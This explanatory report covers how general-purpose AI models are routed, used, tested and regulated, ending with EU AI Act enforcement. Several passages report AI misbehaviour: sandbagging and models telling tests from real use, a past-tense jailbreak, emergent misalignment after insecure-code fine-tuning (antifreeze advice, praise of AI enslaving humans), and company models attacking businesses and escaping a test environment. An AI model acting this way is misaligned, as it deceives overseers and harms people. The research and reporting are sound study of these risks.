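Companies sell models in families because easy requests do not need the most expensive one. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 cost one-eightieth as much for shorter prompts, at $0.10 and $0.50.

A router is meant to send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Suppose an answer costs 1 unit from a small model and 80 from a large one. If the router sends 90% of requests to the small model, the average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 80 = 8.9 units. But the router has to estimate how hard a question is before any model has answered it. A short question such as "Is this contract clause enforceable?" may look easy and go to a model that gives a poor answer.

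OpenAI introduced automatic routing in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, according to 9to5Mac. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described the product as "a single auto-switching system". AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained* reports that on 14 September 2026 OpenAI stopped automatically moving Plus and Pro subscribers from quick answers to longer reasoning, though OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can still switch for safety reasons.

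Cost and usage limits also affect which model answers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes a setting that let an employer send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model. Subscribers to the $200 plan who used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro dropped to GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Sol could serve every level from "Instant" to "Extra High" by using more or less computation, so changing the level did not always change the model.

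### "Experts" inside one model

Some models also contain a kind of router, in a design called mixture of experts. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion of them for each token. The experts are parts of a single network, not separate specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry.

A mixture-of-experts layer has many small networks where an ordinary transformer layer has one. As in MultiModel, a selector chooses a few of them, in this case for each token:

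*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *x* is the token's vector, *E*ᵢ is the output of expert *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the weight the selector gives that output. The weight is zero for every expert the selector leaves out, so the computer can skip those experts' calculations. If the selector gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.7 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's.

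The selector chooses again for every token in every such layer, so a single sentence may use many experts. All the experts learn together from the same loss and share the attention calculations, and none can answer a question alone. Developers do not assign them subjects. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) reports that an open model with eight experts in each layer used them in nearly the same proportions for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers. The choice of experts depended more clearly on the form of the text, such as the indentation of computer code.

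The benefit is less computation. By the rule of two operations per parameter, Qwen4-Max needs about 142 billion operations per token instead of 4.8 trillion. The operator still has to keep all 2.4 trillion parameters in memory, because the model may use any expert for the next token.

### What people use the products for

The most detailed public study of ChatGPT's use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and outside economists. They used software to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming.

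By June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to paid work. Writing was the most common use at work, and about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text users supplied. Many of these are old language-processing tasks that people now do with the same tool they ask for recipes.

The study left out business accounts and programs that call OpenAI's models directly, so it understates how much the models are used for programming. Other products attract different users. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 36% of the Claude conversations it sampled involved computing and mathematical work, mostly programming.

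People have come to use sound and image features heavily since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week spoke to ChatGPT, including those who only dictated text. In September it reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers together generated more than 3 billion images a week. These counts don't show what people use the features for.

### Building a complaint classifier in 2015 and now

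Businesses also use general-purpose models for narrow jobs that once needed a specialized model. A bank, for example, might use one to sort customers' complaints into ten categories, such as card fees, fraud and mortgages.

In 2015 the bank would first have defined the categories and had staff label perhaps 10,000 old complaints. At 30 seconds each, labeling would have taken about 83 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. A specialist would then have turned each complaint into a list of word counts, trained a classifier on 8,000 of them and tested it on the other 2,000. To add a category for faults in the bank's app, the bank would have had to label more complaints and retrain the classifier.

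Now an employee can describe the ten categories in a prompt and send each complaint to a rented model. To add a category, the employee adds a sentence to the prompt. The bank no longer needs the 8,000 training examples or, at first, anyone who knows how to train a model.

It still has to decide what the categories mean. A customer who writes "I never agreed to this charge" may be reporting fraud or disputing a fee, and the model cannot know which department the bank wants to handle it. The bank also needs labelled complaints for a test. If the true accuracy is 90%, the 95% margin of error for a random test set of *n* complaints is roughly:

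1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*)

The margin of error is 2.6 percentage points with 500 complaints but 8.3 with 50, which is too wide to separate a good prompt from a mediocre one. Rare categories need extra examples. If 2% of complaints concern fraud, a random sample of 500 will include about ten of them, so a single mistake changes the measured accuracy for fraud by about 10 percentage points.

The bank's software now has to check the output, because the language model may return a category outside the ten allowed or add an explanation. The bank must also decide whether it may send customers' letters to another company.

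The rented model is cheap at this scale. Processing 100,000 complaints with Muse Ember would cost $6.25 at its November 2026 prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. This assumes 600 tokens of input per complaint (400 for the instructions and 200 for the complaint) and 5 tokens of output. The same job would cost $500 with Claude Fable 5.2, before counting its reasoning, which users cannot turn off. Reasoning is billed as output, and 300 tokens of it per complaint would add $1,200.

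### Energy for the same task

A general-purpose model usually needs much more computation than a small classifier to do the same job. A BERT model with 110 million parameters takes about 0.22 billion operations per token, while Qwen4-Max takes about 142 billion, or roughly 650 times as many. The larger model also has to process its instructions again with every complaint unless its operator can reuse the earlier computation.

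In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024) measured the energy that 88 models used per 1,000 requests. A fine-tuned BERT model caused 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide emissions when classifying the opinions in 1,000 reviews. Two general models, Flan-T5-XL and BLOOMz-7B, caused 2.66 and 4.67 grams, about 8 and 15 times as much. Both general models are far smaller than the largest commercial models, and all three figures are small in absolute terms.

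Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, down by a factor of 33 in a year. That is about 120 times the average of 0.002 watt-hours that Luccioni and colleagues measured for classifying a text in earlier tests. The comparison is rough because Google also counted cooling and idle machines, and most Gemini prompts involve more than classification.

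At Google's figure, the bank's 100,000 prompts would use 24 kilowatt-hours, so the staff time saved on labelling would probably matter more than the energy. A social media company that classifies billions of messages a day has a much stronger reason to train a small model.

### When many products depend on one model

If ten companies rent the same model to classify complaints, one flaw can affect all of them, whereas classifiers they built themselves would make somewhat different mistakes. A flaw can also affect several products from a single provider. In November 2026, Google used Gemini 4 Hydrogen in its search engine, a programming product and an assistant that makes phone calls and payments.

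Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, examined whether shared components make several systems fail the same people. They compared how often every system failed a person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent:

*H* = *P*(all systems fail the same person) / (*P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₖ)

Here *P*₁ is the first system's failure rate, and so on for all *k* systems. Suppose two lenders each make a wrong decision about 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1% of applicants. If both are wrong about 4%, *H* is 4. Separate accuracy figures for each lender would not show this overlap.

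In their first experiments, the researchers trained models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether a person in US census data had a job or health insurance. In one set, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in the other, each model was trained on different people from the same source. The two sets had almost identical error rates, but the models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often. The effect was weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so a comparison of group averages could miss it.

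The results for shared pretrained models were mixed. The researchers used CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected models built from CLIP to share more failures than models trained from scratch, but the CLIP models shared fewer. They suggested that the models trained from scratch had all learned quirks of the same photograph collection, and that CLIP's broader training made this less likely.

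For both pictures and text, failures also overlapped more when developers froze the shared pretrained model and trained only a simple classifier on its output than when they fine-tuned the whole model. Companies that prompt the same rented model also leave its parameters unchanged, so they may be closer to the first case, but the experiments did not test prompting.

Using a different provider may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose independently among three equally likely wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would raise agreement even between unrelated models. But errors were more alike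 between models from the same company, and between larger, more accurate models from different companies. A bank that uses a second leading model to check the first will therefore miss more mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

### When a provider changes or retires a model

A company that rents a model can use it only for as long as the provider offers it, whereas a company that trained its own classifier in 2015 could run it for as long as it kept the files. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close its video generator, Sora, for which it had launched a popular app six months earlier. Axios linked the decision to the high demand for computing power and the company's turn towards business customers.

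OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the end date for developers who used the model in their own software. These developers had six months to switch to another company's model or drop the features that relied on Sora. The closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use on Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

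More often, the provider offers a replacement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to developers for the time being. Google told developers to move from Veo 3.1 to Gemini Omni Flash before 22 October 2026. At the end of November, its separate service for cloud customers still listed Veo 3.1.

Switching to a new model can break existing software, even if the new model is better. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error if a program requires it to use a particular tool. Prices can also change, and Google planned to double the introductory price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December.

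Customers may not notice when a provider changes the model behind a name, whereas an error message would alert them. Google offers fixed model names for software that needs stability, and names ending in "latest" that always point to the newest release. But even a fixed name can lead to a different model once the original is retired. According to TecAdmin, Google was due to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026.

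After such a switch, the bank's complaint classifier would keep running, but it would send some complaints to different departments. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of complaints if they make mistakes on different ones. The accuracy score can therefore stay the same even when there is a large change in which complaints are misrouted. The bank can check for this before switching by running both models on the same recent complaints and having staff review those where the answers differ.

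## Testing and limiting a model that has no fixed task

A bank can test its complaint classifier on last month's complaints because next month's will be similar. The company that supplies the underlying model can't test the model this way for all its customers, because it doesn't know what they will ask the model to do.

### Testing one task and testing a thousand

Suppose a passport gate handles 3,000 travellers in a trial without an error. If each traveller has an independent probability *p* of causing an error, the probability of seeing none is:

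(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

For *p* = 0.1%, this is about 0.05. A gate with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the trial, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the travellers in the trial resemble those who will use the gate later. A new camera or a different mix of ages could make it wrong, but the gate's operator can usually notice such a change and repeat the trial.

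If customers use a general-purpose model for 1,000 different tasks, the same assurance requires 3,000 trials per task, or three million in total. Judging the answers at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours. Even then, if the true failure rate were 0.1% on every task, about 50 of the 1,000 would pass by luck, with no failures in 3,000 trials. Keeping the chance of even one such pass below 5% would take about 9,900 trials per task, or 9.9 million in total.

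Testing a random sample of real requests takes much less work, but it gives little information about rare tasks. Suppose a model always fails at a task that makes up one request in 10,000. A sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of not including that task. If the product answers 100 million requests a day, the model will fail at it 10,000 times a day.

Testers cannot sample uses that nobody has thought of yet. A random sample would also seldom include the inputs that some users look for to make a model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training.

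These calculations are too pessimistic because they treat every task as unrelated to the others. A model that can add up an invoice can probably add up a restaurant bill, so testing one gives some evidence about the other, and broad benchmarks rely on such connections between tasks.

### From broad benchmarks to tests for dangerous abilities

BERT set a record on the GLUE benchmark in 2018, and models soon did so well on it that researchers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE. MMLU then used exam questions instead of language exercises. Hundreds of researchers contributed more than 200 tasks to BIG-bench, published in 2022, many chosen because the models of the time could not do them.

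HELM, a Stanford project from the same year, widened the range of tasks and measured more than accuracy. It ran many models under the same conditions and recorded, among other things, whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right and how well it handled small changes to its input, such as typing errors.

A larger benchmark covers more uses, but its average can hide complete failure on some tasks. A model that scores 100% on 190 tasks and zero on the other 10 still averages 95%.

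Benchmarks also cover only abilities that somebody thought to test. Training on broad data can produce abilities that nobody set out to build, whether or not they appear as suddenly as some researchers have claimed. Developers therefore began to check new models for dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping someone make a biological weapon.

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is relatively easy to test, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score shows that the model has the ability, but the test can't measure how much later models improve on it.

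A model's ability to help make weapons is harder to test, since a realistic test might require the model to do part of the dangerous work. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Safety tests often have to show that a model cannot do something, whereas ordinary benchmarks have to show that it can. A failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or better software might have succeeded. Models can also do worse in a test than they do elsewhere, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

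### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how useful or risky it turns out to be. They give three main reasons for this gap.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model may find the right option through a shortcut, such as a pattern in how people word wrong answers, without being able to solve the problem.

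A valid benchmark can still poorly predict how a model behaves with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were close to those of the more reliable versions. In another study, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous medical answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.

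The third reason, which also causes the sampling problem, is that testers cannot foresee every use of the model, so they cannot predict all the ways it might fail. For example, safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that is rare in the training data.

Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate a system's practical usefulness, because real work is messier than test questions. A safety test can instead understate what a model can do, particularly when later users have better software than the testers had.

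### Two scores for the same model

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large an effect that software can have. This benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A program called a harness shows the game to the model and passes back its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

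| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's parameters were the same in every run. With the Standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and a little reasoning gave a worse score than none. With the Provider Adapter harness, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. The Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same level of effort.

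OpenAI's launch page gives only the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many news reports, including its own, had compared this figure with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes, and neither is the true one. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because all of them get the same help. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's own features. When testing for a dangerous ability, the highest score from any set-up matters most, because an attacker can choose the set-up. A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have recorded 17.5% for a model that could score 98%.

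### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Testing a model is harder because changing one ability can affect others, so a developer can't retest only the one that changed. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025.

Betley works at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the examples never mentioned. The researchers then asked the models about other subjects. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Others praised the Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans.

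The team called this emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini didn't show it unless the researchers asked for code.

Two further comparisons helped narrow down the cause. In Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford notes that fine-tuning on secure code practically never had this effect, so training on code was not enough. The team also compared its models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often, although one of them refused to supply a recipe for napalm. Training on insecure code had therefore done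 something other than remove the model's refusals.

The team got a similar result when it replaced the insecure code with lists of numbers such as 666. Researchers at Imperial College London used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and their models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) wrote correct and incorrect answers to the same questions in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on the incorrect answers, but not on the correct ones. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, which is a practical concern because developers are more likely to miss them in a training set.

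### Explanations and doubts

The OpenAI team proposed that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an unpleasant one. They used a tool that separates a model's internal calculations into recognisable patterns, and found one that was most active on text by toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause misalignment in GPT-4o.

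In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general change of character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the average training prompt in the model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the answers became after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73, where −1 would mean distance predicted the order perfectly. Models that the researchers simply instructed to be evil showed no such pattern.

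The form of the training examples also mattered. The effect became much weaker when Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer functions with the same content. Format changes like this reduced it by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied across questions, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict it.

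Both explanations may be partly right, because Li and colleagues studied openly available models while the OpenAI team's main evidence came from GPT-4o. If misalignment is predictable, a developer could start by testing the prompts most like the training data. But a correlation of −0.73 leaves many exceptions, which the developer would also have to check.

It is also unclear how easily developers can undo the damage. The OpenAI team used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery with financial advice, after 40 examples. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They studied a single model with 14 billion parameters, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result,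 but it is a reason not to rely on a quick repair.

The most systematic comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data and measured each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

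Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ is the rate afterwards. If the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Larger models were not clearly more vulnerable, although Betley's early results had suggested they were. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little partly because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design untouched. Some of Ministral's change may be a loss of ability, because its scores on ordinary tests also fell by almost 7 points.

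Domingues and colleagues also used the eight questions that most earlier studies rely on. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but raised the measure of discrimination by 0.18, an increase that a developer using only those questions would have missed.

Röttger points out that emergent misalignment rarely happens by accident, because harmless data almost never cause it, and that people with bad intentions can already fine-tune a model to do whatever they want. The main lesson for ordinary developers is that after fine-tuning a model on one job, they have to test its behaviour on others, especially if users can still type anything they like.

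### Removing subjects from the training data

Developers can try to build models that lack some dangerous abilities, instead of testing for every one. One way is to delete text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of pretraining data. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on it. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, about 400 times as much text as LIMA's examples contained. They withstood attacks better than models with other safeguards in all cases but one. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not weaken the protection, but it did weaken safeguards that the researchers had added after pretraining.

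Filtering the training data is especially useful for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor how people use them or prevent retraining. But filtering works only for subjects that the developer has identified as dangerous in advance, and a search tool could put the missing information into the model's prompt. Some subjects are also hard to remove without losing useful knowledge. A model that knows nothing about viruses, for example, is of little use to a doctor.

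### Making a small model from a large one

A more ambitious approach is to build a model that can do one job and little else. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines two obstacles to this.

A network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill. In one experiment, researchers gave small networks strings of zeros and ones. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to decide whether four particular positions contained an odd or even number of ones. In the hard task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those positions together. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the hard task alone did.

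A network that has learned the easy tasks can combine their four answers, which is much simpler than working with 16 positions at once. Michaud and colleagues admit that the problem is contrived and that many useful skills do not depend on each other like this. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train them on a broad collection of text.

The second obstacle is that a large model's skills are not stored in separate places. Researchers tried to turn a small general language model, Llama-3.2-1B, into a Python programming specialist by deleting parts of it and then training the rest on Python. This worked better than training a new model of the same size on the same amount of data, even when the new model learned from a larger model's outputs. But after the extra training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for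 Python. The researchers found no section of the network that handled Python and could be separated from the rest.

They also did not test whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities, and a smaller model is safer only if the dangerous abilities are gone. In one of their small artificial networks, they did remove an unwanted skill so thoroughly that brief retraining could not restore it. They used a penalty that pushed the network to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer connections. This has not yet been shown to work on a large language model.

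### The safety case for narrow systems

The engineer Eric Drexler made an influential case for narrow systems in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He proposed that society could get the benefits of very capable AI from a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task, instead of from one general agent. Michaud and colleagues, who cite him, argue that this might lower the risk of people losing control, because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills and a narrow tool lacks most of them. They add that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier to understand and verify. Gary Marcus prefers systems such as AlphaFold for a similar reason, that a program with few abilities has few ways to cause harm.

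The sampling argument supports this view. A weather model cannot write a phishing email, so nobody has to test whether it will.

A narrow system can be very dangerous within its own field. For example, a model that designs molecules may be able to design poisons even if it can't hold a conversation. The number of tasks a system can do is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm it can cause.

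Many narrow services can also behave together in ways that testing each one separately would miss. With 100 services, there are 4,950 pairs, and a chain may involve more than two services. If a general-purpose model chooses which services to call, the whole system again accepts almost any request. Drexler's proposal would then need limits on how services are combined as well as on what each can do.

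Performance is another difficulty. The best systems for programming are now general ones, and companies are unlikely to give up a better product voluntarily. Michaud and colleagues write that the same is true in every field, which is too strong given the results for face recognition. A less accurate narrow system may also cause more harm through ordinary mistakes. In medicine, a general model might recognise an unusual problem that a narrow diagnostic tool was not built to detect.

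Companies can get some of the benefits of a narrow system by restricting the software around a general model. If the bank's program accepts only ten category names and rejects everything else, the worst the model can do with one complaint is send it to the wrong department. The bank can then test the classifier on a sample of complaints, as it did in 2015, even though the model could also write poetry or malicious code. This works because the job needs few outputs. An agent that reads email, browses the web and runs commands is useful largely because nobody has to list its possible actions in advance. Each restriction that makes the agent easier to test therefore also reduces what it can do.

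## 2021 to 2026: from rules for uses to rules for models

Product law usually sets rules according to a product's intended purpose. A meat thermometer and one for sick children may contain the same sensor, but only the children's thermometer has to meet medical rules, because its maker sells it to detect illness. The European Commission applied this principle when it proposed a broad AI law in 2021. General-purpose models did not fit this principle well, and the final law regulates some models directly, as well as uses of AI.

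### A proposal written for separate uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses included ranking job applicants, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people at a distance. The company that supplied a high-risk system, called the provider, would have had to check the training data, test the system's accuracy and design it so people could supervise it.

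A system's intended purpose was the use that the provider stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This suited task-specific models. For example, a bank that has staff label 10,000 complaints to train a classifier already knows what the classifier is for.

GPT-3 had no such purpose. OpenAI had begun selling software companies access to it the year before, and a recruiter could write a prompt that made it rank job applicants. OpenAI did not offer the model for recruitment, so the high-risk duties would not clearly have applied to OpenAI. They could have applied to the recruiter, who could not inspect the training data or correct the model.

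### How the Council and Parliament changed it

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, at first left this gap open on purpose. Under its compromise text of November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, supplying a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the law. A company that used one for a regulated purpose would become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

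The governments had changed their minds by the time they agreed their negotiating position in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's launch. Under that position, a general-purpose system that customers might use for high-risk work would have to meet high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt later. A provider could avoid this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse.

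In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and document their models. France, Germany and Italy objected that November. They wanted binding rules for uses and codes of conduct for model developers.

In December 2023, negotiators agreed on modest duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for the most capable. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It kept the lists of banned and high-risk uses and added a separate chapter on models.

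### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies however the developer distributes the model, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

The Act does not specify how wide the range of tasks must be. The European Commission addressed this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

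Under the EU's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. An earlier draft had suggested 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Commission experts compared eight models that had 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

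By the 6*ND* rule described earlier, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens, and one with 7 billion parameters reaches it after about 2.4 trillion. GPT-3 would have counted, because its training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

A test based on compute alone would also have covered large models that do only one thing. The Commission gives examples of models that exceed 10²³ FLOP but are not general-purpose, including ones for playing chess or video games, modelling the weather and transcribing speech. The speech model passes both parts of the test because it generates language, but it still doesn't count, because transcription is a narrow task and the Act's definition overrides the test. For the same reason, an unusually capable model below 10²³ FLOP can count.

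The guidelines also suggest an answer to the dispute over AlphaFold 3. The model outputs molecular structures, so it fails the test regardless of its training compute. The Commission could still treat it as an exception, but predicting structures in one science looks closer to the Commission's weather example than to GPT-3.

### Duties of model providers and their customers

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU has four main duties:

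- keep technical documents that regulators can examine
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply the first two kinds of information unless the model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, but can argue that the model is not as capable as the Act presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users.

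Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model is responsible for the product's use. The bank in the earlier example could use a rented model to sort complaints without taking on the duties that apply to high-risk systems. If it built a system to assess people's creditworthiness with the same model, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model's parameters had not changed.

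Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model normally becomes a model provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only its changes to the model. Few companies will reach that amount. For comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Codex on 100 billion tokens, about a third of the 300 billion used to train a GPT-3 model of similar size.

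This rule spares small businesses paperwork, but compute is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. Betley's team made GPT-4o broadly malicious by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the compute originally used to train it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for these models began. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine for model providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September a spokesman for the Commission said it could also recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

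The Office began with requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable because his firm represents model providers. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The other concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, such requests come before formal proceedings, and the Office can evaluate a model itself if the replies are inadequate.

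In October the Commission confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had admitted that their software attacked other businesses during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. One target was Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover a model that its developer is still testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies if the model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will cause legal disputes.

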